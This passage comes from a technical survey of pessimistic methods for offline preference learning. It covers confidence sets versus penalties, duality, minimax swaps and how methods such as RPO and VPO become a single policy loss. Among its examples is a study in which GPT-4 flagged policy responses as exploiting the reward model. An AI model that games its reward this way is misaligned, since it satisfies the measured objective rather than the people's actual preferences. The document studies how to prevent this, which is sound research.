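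For linear rewards and Gaussian noise, the set is an ellipsoid and the minimum has a formula, which is the LinUCB index with the bonus subtracted instead of added. No such formula exists for neural networks. Zhan and colleagues call this minimization "computationally hard in general", and Liu and colleagues list it among the obstacles to using such methods in language-model experiments. The radius ζ is also difficult to choose, because the theory doesn't specify the constant c and K is hard to estimate for a large network. In practice one would have to tune ζ, so the constraint has little advantage over a penalty in this respect.

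Confidence sets remain useful for theory. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a likelihood set of the same kind to analyse which comparisons a learner should request. *OPRIDE* (2026) also combines a confidence set with pessimistic values, then requests comparisons between the policies on which the remaining rewards differ most.

### First relaxations

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made Uehara and Sun's method practical for simulated robots. They started from the total variation constraint. For a fixed policy π, the worst transition model T solves

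minimize V(π,T) subject to D(T) ≤ ξ,

where D(T) is the average squared distance from the maximum-likelihood model and V(π,T) is the policy's expected return under T. The standard Lagrangian form replaces the constraint with a multiplier λ:

maximize over λ ≥ 0, minimize over T: V(π,T) + λ(D(T) − ξ).

Rigter and colleagues then made three changes. They fixed λ by hand, so the radius ξ became an irrelevant constant and they dropped it. They moved the weight from D to V by dividing through by λ. Finally, they replaced D(T) with the ordinary negative log-likelihood, for simplicity and speed. With L(T) for its average over the log and η for the weight on the value, the loss for the model is

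ηV(π,T) + L(T).

This last change replaces one measure of fit with another that generally differs from it. The result is therefore the penalized form of the likelihood constraint, not of the constraint the derivation began with. The algorithm, RAMBO, also does not fully solve the inner problem. It alternates between a few updates that raise the policy's value and a few that lower this loss, so the model gradually becomes more pessimistic where the logged data are sparse.

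On 12 datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance, RAMBO averaged 69. Without the value term it averaged 58, and the best competing method averaged 64. The comparison somewhat favors RAMBO, because the researchers tried three settings on each dataset, including one with η = 0, and reported the best. When they chose the setting without access to the simulator and trained again, RAMBO averaged 65, which still suggests that the term helps. But η = 0 worked best on some datasets, and on six maze tasks RAMBO averaged only 11, while the best method that learns no model averaged 63.

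Zhan and colleagues credit RAMBO for the feasible version of their own method, which they describe in an appendix. With a fixed multiplier λ, it is

maximize over π, minimize over r: V(π,r) + λN L(r).

The factor N appears because the penalty applies to the summed loss. Dividing the objective by λN gives ηV(π,r) + L(r) with η = 1/(λN), which is RAMBO's weighted loss with a reward in place of the transition model. Gradient steps can train both the policy and the reward. A reward step needs one response from the current policy, one from the baseline and one comparison from the dataset, so there is no need to construct the confidence set.

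Liu and colleagues remark that the sample complexity of this version was unknown. The original paper supports this, since its theorem applies to the constrained method and its appendix derives gradients without proving a rate. The proof doesn't transfer as it stands, because with a fixed multiplier the inner minimization chooses a reward that fits the data worse whenever that lowers V enough. That reward may lie outside the set on which the error bounds hold, and how far outside can vary by policy.

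## From constraint to penalty: how the radius and the coefficient correspond

Under Lagrangian duality, the standard theory for replacing a constraint with a penalty, the penalized problem can lead to the same policy as the constrained one, but the coefficient needed depends on that policy.

### A lower bound for every coefficient

Write L_min for the lowest preference loss in the class of rewards, and call the lowest V(π,r) in the confidence set the constrained worst case for π. For any η > 0, define

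B(π,η) = min over r of { V(π,r) + (L(r) − L_min − ζ)/η },

where the minimum now runs over the whole class. Multiplying by η and dropping constants gives ηV + L, so this is the penalized problem with a different scale and origin.

For a reward inside the confidence set, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression in braces is at most V(π,r). Therefore B(π,η) is at most the constrained worst case. This is weak duality, which needs no assumption about the class, so it also holds for neural networks.

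The bound may be loose, though. In the three-response example with rewards from 0 to 5 and ζ = 0.5, the constrained worst case for always answering a was 0.21. The bound is −0.91 at η = 0.2, 0.21 at η = 0.8, and −0.25 at η = 2. At η = 0.2, the worst reward still rates a above b by 2.2, which leaves most of the radius unused. At η = 2, it rates b above a by 5, which is far outside the set.

The best η closes the gap completely if the class is convex and ζ is positive. A class is convex if every weighted average of two rewards in it is also in it. Since V is linear in r and L is convex, the constrained problem is then a convex one. With ζ > 0, the maximum-likelihood reward satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition, and together these facts give equality, or strong duality. (If the worst reward in the whole class already lies within the radius, the best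 η is infinite and the likelihood plays no part.)

All rewards between 0 and 5 form a convex class, as do rewards linear in fixed features with bounded weights. The functions that a neural network of a given size can represent usually don't. To see what can go wrong, take a class of just three rewards:

| | Excess loss L − L_min | V of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
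| Reward 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

With ζ = 0.02, the constrained worst case is 0.9. The best bound is only 0.5, at η = 0.04, because the penalized minimum falls on reward 1 or reward 3 for every coefficient, never reward 2. When there is such a gap, the bound is still valid but too pessimistic, so it can make a good policy look bad.

### Norm and squared norm

With linear rewards and a quadratic approximation to the loss, both problems have formulas. Let r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), where φ is a known feature vector. Then V(π,r) = θᵀv, where v is the average feature vector under π minus the average under the baseline. Near the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂,

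L(θ) ≈ L_min + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Write V̂ = θ̂ᵀv for the estimated value, and define the policy's uncertainty norm

u = √(vᵀH⁻¹v).

This norm is large if the policy differs from the baseline in feature directions that the comparisons hardly tested. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the constrained worst case is

V̂ − √(2ζ)·u.

For the penalty, completing the square as in the RBMLE index, but with the opposite sign, gives

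min over θ of { V + (L − L_min)/η } = V̂ − (η/2)·u².

The penalty's worst parameter is θ̂ − ηH⁻¹v, and its excess loss is η²u²/2. Setting this equal to ζ gives the matching coefficient:

η = √(2ζ)/u.

At this η the two problems have the same worst reward, but the penalty lowers the policy's score by only half as much as the constraint does, because the excess loss at the worst reward raises the penalized score. The term −ζ/η in B subtracts the other half. When η is fixed, this term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores highest, but without it the penalized score is not a lower bound on the policy's value.

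The approximation is accurate only for small η. Once a reward gets a comparison badly wrong, the logistic loss grows roughly linearly as the reward gets worse, and V falls linearly too. Above some threshold, ηV falls faster than L rises, and only the limits of the class keep the worst reward finite. In the three-response example, the threshold is about η = 2.

### Two policies, one coefficient

The matching η depends on u, so it differs between policies. Suppose ζ = 0.02, so √(2ζ) = 0.2, and the learner must choose between a policy A close to the baseline and a policy B farther from it.

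| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value V̂ | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Uncertainty norm u | 1 | 4 |
| Score under the constraint | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Matching η | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Penalized score with η = 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Penalized score with η = 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.8 |

B is the better choice under the constraint, but A is better under the penalty with η = 0.2, which is the right coefficient for A. With that coefficient, the worst-case reward for B has an excess loss of 0.32, sixteen times the radius. Lowering η to 0.05 makes B the better choice again, but the coefficient needn't be exact, since any η below 0.093 does the same.

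Cen and colleagues allow for this dependence in their account of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). Let J(r,π) be the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, ℓ(r) the preference loss summed over the comparisons, and α the weight on the value. Their equation 24 reads, with ℓ_min for the lowest summed loss,

argmax over π of min over r of { J(r,π) + ℓ(r)/α } = argmax over π of min { J(r,π) : ℓ(r) ≤ ℓ_min + δ(π,α) }.

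Here δ(π,α) is the radius at which the constrained and penalized minimizations for π have the same solution. In the linear approximation, this radius is Nη²u²/2 for the summed loss.

The equation is not quite right. For each policy, the penalized score equals the constrained score plus δ(π,α)/α and a constant. The right-hand side drops δ(π,α)/α, which varies between policies, so the two sides can have different maximizers. With η = 0.05 in the example, A's worst-case value is 0.45 and B's is 0.40, so A maximizes the right-hand side, but B maximizes the penalized score.

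Their main conclusion, that VPO is a form of pessimism, still holds after this correction, and another result in the paper makes it more precise. Cen and colleagues prove that their learned reward r̂ and policy π̂ form a saddle point: r̂ minimizes the penalized score for π̂, and π̂ is the best policy for r̂. Let the radius be ζ̂ = L(r̂) − L_min. No reward within this radius gives π̂ a lower value than r̂ does, because such a reward would also have a lower penalized score. Under r̂, no other policy does better than π̂, so no other policy can have a higher worst case. Hence π̂ solves the constrained problem with the single radius ζ̂, provided that the objective in both problems includes the KL penalty.

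A fixed η corresponds to one radius at the solution, but not across all the policies the learner compares before reaching it. That radius is the excess preference loss of the learned reward, which can be measured after training but not set beforehand. This argument assumes a convex class of rewards and a learner that can choose any distribution over responses. It doesn't apply when the learner can only choose A or B, because a saddle point may not exist.

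### Recovering the constrained policy

Going from a radius to a coefficient requires less, because the policies can form any set, including just A and B. Let π̂ now be the policy with the highest constrained worst case for a given ζ, and let η̂ be the coefficient that makes its bound exact. For any other policy π,

B(π,η̂) ≤ worst case of π ≤ worst case of π̂ = B(π̂,η̂).

The first inequality follows from weak duality, the second holds because π̂ is the best policy under the constraint, and the equality follows from strong duality. So π̂ also maximizes the penalized objective with coefficient η̂. If the objective includes a KL penalty with β > 0 and the learner can choose any distribution, the maximizer is unique, so solving the penalized problem yields π̂.

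In the example, η̂ is 0.05, the matching coefficient of B. But η̂ = √(2ζ)/u depends on the uncertainty norm u of the policy the learner is looking for, so computing η̂ requires already having the solution.

### A guarantee for the penalized method

Liu and colleagues proved the missing rate for the penalized method in Theorem 5.3 of *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. This result underlies their practical algorithm, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The theorem assumes realizability, rewards between 0 and R, and a finite coverage coefficient C for the comparison policy π.

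Let KL(π) be the average divergence of π from the reference policy. The method picks the policy π̂ with the highest score

S(π) = min over r of { V(π,r) + L(r)/η } − β KL(π).

Since r\* is in the class, the minimum for π̂ is at most V(π̂,r\*) + L(r\*)/η. Combining this with S(π̂) ≥ S(π) and rearranging gives

V(π,r\*) − V(π̂,r\*) ≤ max over r of { V(π,r\*) − V(π,r) + [L(r\*) − L(r)]/η } + β KL(π).

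The left side is the gap, or how far the learned policy falls short of π. As in the constrained proof, the right side doesn't depend on π̂, so only the coverage of π matters.

Next, let z be the typical error of r on the data, which is the denominator in the coverage coefficient. By the definition of coverage, V(π,r\*) − V(π,r) is at most Cz. The likelihood limits z in turn, because with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the class satisfies

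L(r\*) − L(r) ≤ −2m²z² + 3 log(K/δ)/N.

Here K is a covering number of the class, much like the one in the constrained rate. The constant m is a lower bound on the slope of σ between −R and R, and the paper uses m = 1/(1 + e^R)². (Liu and colleagues call it κ. In the constrained rate above, κ stood for the inverse of the exact smallest slope.)

What remains is to maximize Cz − 2m²z²/η over z. The maximum is at z = Cη/(4m²), which gives

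gap ≤ C²η/(8m²) + 3 log(K/δ)/(ηN) + β KL(π).

This calculation shows why the proof doesn't need a confidence set. A penalized worst reward may lie outside any given radius, but the amount it can lower π's value grows at most like z, while its loss in likelihood grows like z². The first term in the bound limits the effect of rewards that lie too far away, and it increases with η. The second accounts for the possibility that r\* fits the data slightly worse than other rewards, and it increases as η falls.

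If C were known, one would choose η to balance the two terms. With ι = √(log(K/δ)), the best choice is η = (m/C)·ι·√(24/N), and the two terms add up to

(√6/4)·2C·ι/(m√N).

Since C is unknown, Liu and colleagues leave it out of η and set η = m·ι·√(24/N). The sum becomes

(√6/4)·(C² + 1)·ι/(m√N).

With β also set to 1/√N, the KL term adds KL(π)/√N. The guarantee shrinks like 1/√N whether or not the coverage C is known, but the factor is 2C when it is known and C² + 1 when it isn't. The factors are equal at C = 1, but at C = 10 they are 20 and 101, so not knowing the coverage makes the guarantee about five times worse. The constrained method has a guarantee linear in C for every comparison policy at once, with a single radius. This is again the difference between the norm and its square, which appears here as C versus C².

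With high probability, the constrained method does at least as well as the baseline policy, for which C = 0. The penalized method has a weaker guarantee. Its bound still contains 3 log(K/δ)/(ηN) when C = 0, because a policy with a good penalized score can do worse than the baseline under r\*, by as much as the excess loss of r\* divided by η. This possible shortfall shrinks like 1/√N.

### The constants in the theorem

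Three details in the proof affect the constants but not the rate in N. The most important is m, the paper's lower bound on the slope of σ over this range. The exact minimum slope is e^R times larger. For R = 5, the paper's bound makes 1/m about 22,000, while the exact slope makes it about 150. With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, N = 10,000 and C = 1, the theorem bounds the gap by about 1,100 plus the KL term, although the gap can never exceed 5. Using the exact slope reduces the 1,100 to about 7.6, which is still too large to guarantee anything. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 2.3 million comparisons.

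The theorem follows with the coefficient η given in the main text. The appendix also states η without the factor m, but this makes the first term of the bound proportional to 1/m², so the theorem no longer follows as stated.

Finally, the constant 8 depends on the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions being at least the square of their total variation distance. Under the paper's definition of the Hellinger distance, it is only guaranteed to be at least half that square, so the 8 should be a 4.

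The formula for η is therefore a poor guide in practice. For the same numbers, it gives about 0.000009, while Liu and colleagues chose 0.005 in their experiments by comparing validation losses. The theorem is more useful for adjusting η as the amount of data changes, since it implies that η should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples.

Cen and colleagues also prove a rate of order 1/√N for VPO with linear rewards. Their bound also contains a squared uncertainty norm, but for the learned policy relative to the baseline rather than for the comparison policy. To know in advance that this norm is small, one needs data covering every feature direction the learned policy might exploit. This is a stronger requirement than in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which needs coverage only of the comparison policy.

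### Converting between conventions

Papers put the coefficient in different places, and some sum the loss while others average it. The table converts these conventions to the η used here. The last column shows each coefficient for N = 10,000 and η = 0.01.

| Convention | Objective minimized over r | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ηV + L | η | η = 0.01 |
| Cen and colleagues | αV + N·L | η = α/N | α = 100 |
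| Zhan and colleagues | V + λN·L | η = 1/(λN) | λ = 0.01 |
| Multiplier μ on the average loss | V + μ(L − L_min − ζ) | η = 1/μ | μ = 100 |

The theorem of Cen and colleagues sets α = √N, which corresponds to η = 1/√N in the common units, the same order as in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. The constrained theory gives this order too, for a given policy, because ζ is of order 1/N and the matching coefficient is √(2ζ)/u.

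Whether the loss is a sum or an average matters when someone reuses a setting on a larger dataset. If the loss is a sum and α stays the same, quadrupling the data cuts η to a quarter, so the method becomes less cautious faster than it should under the theory. If the loss is an average and η stays the same, the subtraction (η/2)u² doesn't shrink, however much data there is. Training code usually averages the loss over each batch, so the second mistake is probably easier to make.

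### Penalties on individual responses

Some recent methods keep an explicit measure of uncertainty, so they do not need to match η to a policy. They avoid the nested search by penalizing each response separately. The worst reward is then the same for every policy, and the usual closed-form solution or reinforcement learning algorithm applies to it directly.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, let the reward of each response vary within an interval r̂(x,y) ± w(x,y). Whatever the policy, the worst case is r̂ − w. The best policy under the KL penalty is therefore proportional to

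π_ref(y|x) exp((r̂(x,y) − w(x,y))/β),

which is the ordinary solution times exp(−w/β), renormalized. In principle one can apply this factor to a finished DPO model without retraining it.

Finding w is the hard part. Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as nodes of a graph and weight each edge by the number of comparisons between the two responses it joins. They derive a confidence ellipsoid for the rewards on this graph, then take w to be the largest error the ellipsoid allows for each response. Because w comes from a constraint, it is a norm rather than a squared norm.

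The proof requires a connected graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two responses. In the three-response example, nobody compared c with anything, and applying the formula anyway would give c an uncertainty of zero. The method therefore offers no protection against the kind of response that causes overoptimization in that example. Preference datasets for language models often have only one or two comparisons per prompt, so almost every response the model could write is, like c, one that nobody has compared with anything.

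The experiments don't settle whether this matters. In a small gridworld with unevenly distributed comparisons, the robust policy earned 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and violated a safety constraint 73% less often. The test on a language model with half a billion parameters replaced w with a score based on how clearly the DPO model separated the preferred response from the rejected one, and accuracy on held-out preferences stayed at 58%.

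Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure uncertainty in a feature space instead, so they can assign a sensible penalty to a response even if nobody has compared it with another. They train a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector h, keeping mainly what helps to predict preferences. During reinforcement learning, they subtract from the reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance between h and the vectors of typical SFT responses, which is the distance measured in units of those vectors' spread. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model tended to be unusually far from the SFT responses.

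The paper describes this penalty as equivalent to worst-case optimization over a confidence region. With a linear reward θᵀh and all θ within distance √B of the estimate, the lowest reward for a single response is θ̂ᵀh − √B·‖h‖, where the norm is again relative to the spread of SFT responses. But the derivation then swaps the minimum over θ with the average over responses, which can change the result. Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability, with features h and −h. Any error in θ that lowers the reward of one answer raises that of the other by the same amount, so the policy's worst-case value equals its estimated value. The penalty on individual responses still subtracts √B·‖h‖. This penalty is always at least as large as the penalty on the policy as a whole, so the method is pessimistic, but more than the constrained problem requires.

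The extra caution did not visibly hurt performance in the experiments. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with and without the penalty, using the same reward model, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. On prompts that test for harmful answers, the penalized version won 39% of comparisons and lost 16%. On prompts that test helpfulness, it won 28% and lost 24%. The remaining comparisons were ties. These results support uncertainty-based penalties in general, but they don't test the penalty on likelihood.

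### Computing the multiplier

Another option is to keep a constraint on the whole policy and search for its multiplier. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, do this for a different constraint. They maximize one learned reward, such as safety, while requiring a second, such as helpfulness, to reach a given average. If some policy exceeds the required average, strong duality holds, and the policy for the best multiplier is the unique solution of the constrained problem. The policy has a closed form for each multiplier, so the search is over a single number. The multiplier goes up if the second reward's average is too low and down if it is too high.

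In their test, each prompt had only two candidate responses. The search cut the average shortfall in helpfulness on the training prompts from 0.24 to 0.0006, measured by the learned reward itself. Latham and Moharrami point out that their analysis assumes exact averages, which is a substantial requirement when a model can write any text.

The same kind of search would work for a likelihood constraint if the class of rewards is convex. Each round would solve the penalized problem for some η, measure the excess loss of the resulting reward, and lower η if the excess is above ζ or raise it if it is below. About six rounds of bisection on a logarithmic scale would narrow η from a hundredfold range to within 10%. But each round is a full training run, and ζ itself would need tuning, so tuning η directly is simpler.

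## May 2024: swapping the maximum and the minimum

With a penalty in place of the confidence set, the problem is still nested, because the learner must find the worst reward for each candidate policy. Around May 2024, Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues independently removed the nesting by reversing the order of the two optimizations. With KL(π) as before, let

G(π,r) = η[V(π,r) − β KL(π)] + L(r).

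The learner chooses π to make G large, and an adversary chooses r to make it small. In the original max-min problem, the adversary sees the policy before choosing a reward. In the min-max problem, the learner sees the reward before choosing a policy.

### Only one order has a formula

For a fixed policy, the KL term is a constant and the adversary minimizes ηV + L. The logistic loss rules out a closed form for this even with linear rewards (the earlier formula relied on a quadratic approximation). For a fixed reward, L is the constant, and the best policy is the closed-form solution π_r from the Background. Its value is β log Z minus the baseline's reward, so the min-max objective becomes a single minimization:

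minimize over r: η E[β log Z(x) − r(x,y′)] + L(r), with y′ drawn from the baseline policy.

In the three-response example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, the baseline answers a or b with equal probability, β = 1 and η = 0.8. The minimizing reward gives a the maximum of 5 and c the minimum of 0, so only a's lead over b remains to be found. The minimizing lead is about 1.25, and the corresponding policy answers a 78% of the time, b 22% and c 0.1%. If this policy is fixed instead, its worst reward is the same one. The policy and the reward are each optimal against the other, so the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference in this example.

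In general it can. For any policy π and reward r,

min over r′ of G(π,r′) ≤ G(π,r) ≤ max over π′ of G(π′,r),

so the max-min value is never above the min-max value. It may be strictly below, because moving second is an advantage.

### Fan's theorem and the convex-like condition

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order doesn't matter in finite games when both players can randomize. Later generalizations assumed that the players' choices lie in linear spaces. Ky Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report from December 1952 with a journal article of the same title in 1953, removed that assumption. Liu and colleagues apply his theorem under four conditions:

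- The policies can form any set, provided that G is concave-like on it. Liu and colleagues allow every distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce. This set is convex, since a mixture of two such distributions is another one.
- G is concave in the policy. V is linear in π, and the KL divergence is convex in π but enters with a minus sign.
- The class of rewards is compact. When there are finitely many prompts and responses, this means closed and bounded. G must also be lower semicontinuous in the reward, so that a tiny change in r cannot make G drop by a jump. This holds because V and L are continuous in r.
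- G is convex-like in the reward. For any rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight w between 0 and 1, the class must contain a reward r₃ with

G(π,r₃) ≤ w G(π,r₁) + (1 − w) G(π,r₂) for every policy π.

Fan called this property convexity. Maurice Sion, who used the name "convexlike" in a 1958 paper on minimax theorems, credits Fan with the definition.

The difficulty is that the same r₃ must work for every policy. For a single policy, whichever of r₁ and r₂ gives the lower G would suffice. If the class is convex, the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ works for all policies, because V is linear in r and L is convex.

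A class can also be convex-like without being convex. The two rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 5) from the three-response example form such a class when the baseline never answers c. Both fit the comparison equally well, and the first gives a V lower by 5π(c) for every policy. The first can therefore serve as r₃ for any weight, so the swap is exact even though the class has only two members.

### Two rewards that break the swap

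Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, no comparisons, and only two candidate rewards, (1,0) and (0,1). The reference and baseline policies are both uniform, with β = 0.5 and η = 1. The loss L is zero because there is no data.

If the policy gives the first response probability p, the adversary can always reduce V to −|p − ½|, so the max-min policy is uniform. If the adversary chooses the reward first, the learner shifts towards the response with the higher reward. The two rewards tie for the minimum, so either can be the solution. The table assumes (1,0).

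| | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Value of the objective | 0 | 0.22 |
| Lowest G of that policy over both rewards | 0 | −0.54 |

The min-max policy is confident about something for which there is no evidence, and it does badly if the other reward is true. Pessimism was supposed to prevent this kind of error.

Fan's proof shows where the missing condition matters. Suppose that no single reward holds every policy to at most 0.1. Then, by compactness, some finite list of policies contains, for every reward, a policy that exceeds 0.1. Fan merges the policies on this list two at a time until one policy exceeds 0.1 against every reward. Sion remarks that in theorems of this type compactness and semicontinuity serve only to reduce the problem to finite dimensions, so merging is the main step. In the example, the list consists of (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12,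 0.88), one for each reward. Their even mixture is the uniform policy, which gets 0 against both rewards, and no other mixture has a higher worst-case value. Merging fails here because it requires G to be convex-like in the reward, and G is not.

Adding the average reward (½,½) closes the gap. Under this reward all policies have V = 0, so the learner's best choice is to stay at the reference policy, and both orders give the uniform policy and the value 0. The larger class still isn't convex-like, because no reward in it can stand in for an average such as (0.9, 0.1). The condition is sufficient for the swap but not necessary, and this example needs only the average (½,½).

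Adding preference data changes which average of the rewards matters. Suppose the data is a single comparison in which an annotator prefers the first response, and let η = 2. With the three rewards, the max-min policy gives the first response a probability of 69%, but the comparison doesn't change the min-max policy, which is still uniform. If the class contains every reward between (1,0) and (0,1), the max-min and min-max policies both give the first response 70%.

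### From equal values to equal policies

Fan's theorem equates two numbers, but the learner needs a policy. Theorem 5.6 of Liu and colleagues supplies the missing step. Let v be the common value, π̂ a max-min policy, r̂ a min-max reward and π_r̂ the best policy for r̂. Then

v = min over r of G(π̂,r) ≤ G(π̂,r̂) ≤ max over π of G(π,r̂) = v.

The difference between the two ends of this chain is the duality gap of the pair. It is zero, so both inequalities are equalities. The second equality means that π̂ is a best response to r̂. It remains to show that r̂ has only one best response, which follows from the identity in the Background:

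G(π,r̂) = G(π_r̂,r̂) − ηβ KL(π‖π_r̂).

Any policy other than π_r̂ has a positive KL divergence from it and so a lower G. Therefore π̂ = π_r̂. The learner can solve the max-min problem by solving the min-max problem and taking the optimal policy for the resulting reward. The 1/√N guarantee for the penalized method also applies to this policy.

(In the formal definition of the game, equation 5.2 of the paper draws the second response from the reference policy, while equations 3.2 and 4.1 and the uniqueness lemma draw it from the baseline policy. This is probably a slip. The proof works for either choice, but the two games generally have different solutions, and the practical loss follows from the one with the baseline policy.)

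The two policies match only on prompts that occur in the training distribution. For a new prompt distribution, Liu and colleagues assume that no prompt is more than C times as likely as it was in training. Their bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy then grows by a factor of C.

At β = 0, the max-min and min-max values can still be equal, but the policies may differ. In the earlier example, which has no data and allows all rewards between (1,0) and (0,1), the max-min policy is uniform, the min-max reward is (½,½), and both values are 0. Without a KL term, every policy is optimal for the reward (½,½), so a solver could return the policy that always gives the first response, whose worst-case V is −½. The closed form for π_r also needs β > 0, since it divides the reward by β.

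A small positive β makes the best response unique but doesn't pin it down very firmly. Let v now be the max-min value, whether or not the swap is exact, and suppose the learner finds a reward r̃ for which the best achievable G is at most v + ε. Since G(π̂,r̃) is at least v, the same identity gives

KL(π̂‖π_r̃) ≤ ε/(ηβ).

ε covers both imperfect optimization and any gap between the two orders. In the example with two rewards, ε is 0.217 and ηβ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.43, which equals the divergence of the uniform policy from (0.88, 0.12). Realistic coefficients are much smaller. With η = 0.005, as in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, and β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, an error of 0.001 in the objective allows a divergence of 2. The max-min policy may then give its own typical responses about seven times the probability that the learned policy gives them. In the theorem behind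 the guarantee, η and β both shrink like 1/√N, so the optimization error must shrink like 1/N to keep the bound on the divergence fixed.

### Starting from the reward

Cen and colleagues reach the same conclusion using their Lemma 1, the saddle-point result mentioned earlier, instead of a minimax theorem. For fixed data, their objective is G multiplied by N, with rewards that average zero under the calibration policy.

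One half of the lemma is immediate, because π_r̂ is by definition the best policy for r̂. For the other half, let F(r) be the highest G that any policy achieves under r, so that r̂ minimizes F. A small change in r also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on F because the policy was already optimal. The gradient of F at r̂ therefore equals the gradient of G at r̂ with the policy held fixed at π_r̂, a result known as Danskin's theorem. Since r̂ minimizes F, no small step within the class lowers F to first order, so none lowers G(π_r̂,r) to first order either. Because G is convex in r, no larger step within the class lowers it, and r̂ is the worst reward for π_r̂.

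It follows that π_r̂ is also the max-min policy, by the same reasoning that earlier made it the solution of a constrained problem.

The argument needs a convex class, since otherwise there may be no small steps to take. With only (1,0) and (0,1), the reward (1,0) minimizes F, but its own policy does better under it than under (0,1). The proof doesn't use compactness, but it assumes that a minimizing reward exists, and an unbounded class may not have one. In the three-response example with a as the calibration policy, lowering the rewards of b and c always reduces the objective, so no finite reward is optimal, although the corresponding policies approach one that always answers a. A minimizer does exist if there are finitely many responses and the calibration policy gives each one positive probability, because large rewards that average zero must then give some response a very high value,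 which makes log Z large.

### Linear, Lipschitz and neural rewards

Liu and colleagues give linear and Lipschitz classes as examples that satisfy the convexity condition. The linear class does satisfy it, and is also compact if the weights range over a closed, bounded and convex set.

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its value changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. The average of two such functions is also Lipschitz with constant K, so the class is convex. Liu and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a compact set of prompts and responses, which makes the class compact too. The swap is therefore exact for this class, but the accompanying guarantee isn't useful. The guarantee depends on the logarithm of a covering number at a resolution proportional to 1/N. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, this logarithm grows like Nᵈ, so the bound on the gap grows like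 N^((d−1)/2) and doesn't shrink with more comparisons even when d = 1. A finer analysis might give a slow rate, but the 1/√N in the corollary holds only for much smaller classes. For linear rewards, the logarithm grows only like d log N, so both the swap and the guarantee are useful.

Neural networks with bounded weights are only some of the Lipschitz functions, even if all such networks are Lipschitz, and the average of two networks may not be a network of the same size. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes a·max(0, wz + b) for a number z. With a = 1 and b = 0, it outputs max(0, z) when w = 1 and max(0, −z) when w = −1. The average of these two outputs is |z|/2, which slopes on both sides of zero and so needs two hidden units. Averaging the weights instead gives w = 0, and the resulting network always outputs zero.

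A large network might contain a good approximation to every average, and the convex-like condition does leave some room for error. Let d(x,y) now be the amount by which r₃ exceeds the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ on a response. The KL terms cancel, and the condition becomes

η E[max over y of d(x,y) − d(x,y′)] ≤ w L(r₁) + (1 − w) L(r₂) − L(r₃), with y′ drawn from the baseline policy.

The right side is positive if r₃ fits the comparisons better than r₁ and r₂ do on average, which allows some overrating on the left. But overoptimization comes from rewards that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. If all three fit the data equally well, the right side is zero, and r₃ must not rate any response higher, relative to the baseline, than the average does. Any approximation error in the wrong direction then violates the condition. A small violation need not create a large gap, but neither Liu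 and colleagues nor Cen and colleagues bound the gap for neural rewards. The same question applies to the implicit rewards that a policy network of fixed size can express.

There is an exact swap for any compact class if the adversary may choose a weighted ensemble of rewards instead of a single one. G is linear in the ensemble's weights, so the minimax theorem applies, and for a fixed policy the adversary gains nothing from mixing, so the max-min problem is unchanged. Write r̄ for the ensemble's average reward. The problem becomes

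minimize over ensembles: η E[β log Z(x) − r̄(x,y′)] + the weighted average of L(r) over the ensemble,

where Z is computed from r̄. In the example with two rewards, the best ensemble weights them equally and recovers the uniform policy. However, the learner would have to train several reward models at once. The average of their losses also isn't a function of r̄ alone, so this version cannot become a loss for a single policy.

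## May 2024: one loss over the policy

After the swap, the learner has one minimization left, over rewards:

minimize over r: η E[β log Z(x) − r(x,y′)] + L(r), with y′ drawn from the baseline policy.

The sum Z(x) is as hard to compute here as in the derivation of DPO, but it cancels again, this time because the objective subtracts the baseline's reward.

### How log Z cancels

The Background rearranged the closed-form policy into r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, which holds for every response. Applied to a baseline response y′, it gives

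β log Z(x) − r(x,y′) = −β log(π_r(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

The left side is the quantity inside the expectation. So the best achievable value under r, measured against the baseline and net of the KL penalty, depends only on the probability that π_r assigns to the baseline's responses. If r assigns high values to other responses, π_r shifts probability to them and away from the baseline's responses.

The three-response example illustrates this. Its true reward (1, 0.5, 0) and mistaken reward (1, 0.5, 5) fit the comparison equally well. With a as the baseline and β = 1, the policy for the true reward raises the probability of a from 0.45 to 0.59, which makes the value term −0.27. The policy for the mistaken reward lowers that probability to 0.07, which makes the term 1.82. With η = 0.1, the mistaken reward therefore scores 0.21 worse, although no comparison involved c.

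The remaining steps are to write L in terms of the implicit reward, as DPO does, and to drop ηβ E[log π_ref(y′|x)], which doesn't depend on the policy being trained. This leaves

minimize over π: L(β log(π/π_ref)) + ηβ E[−log π(y′|x)].

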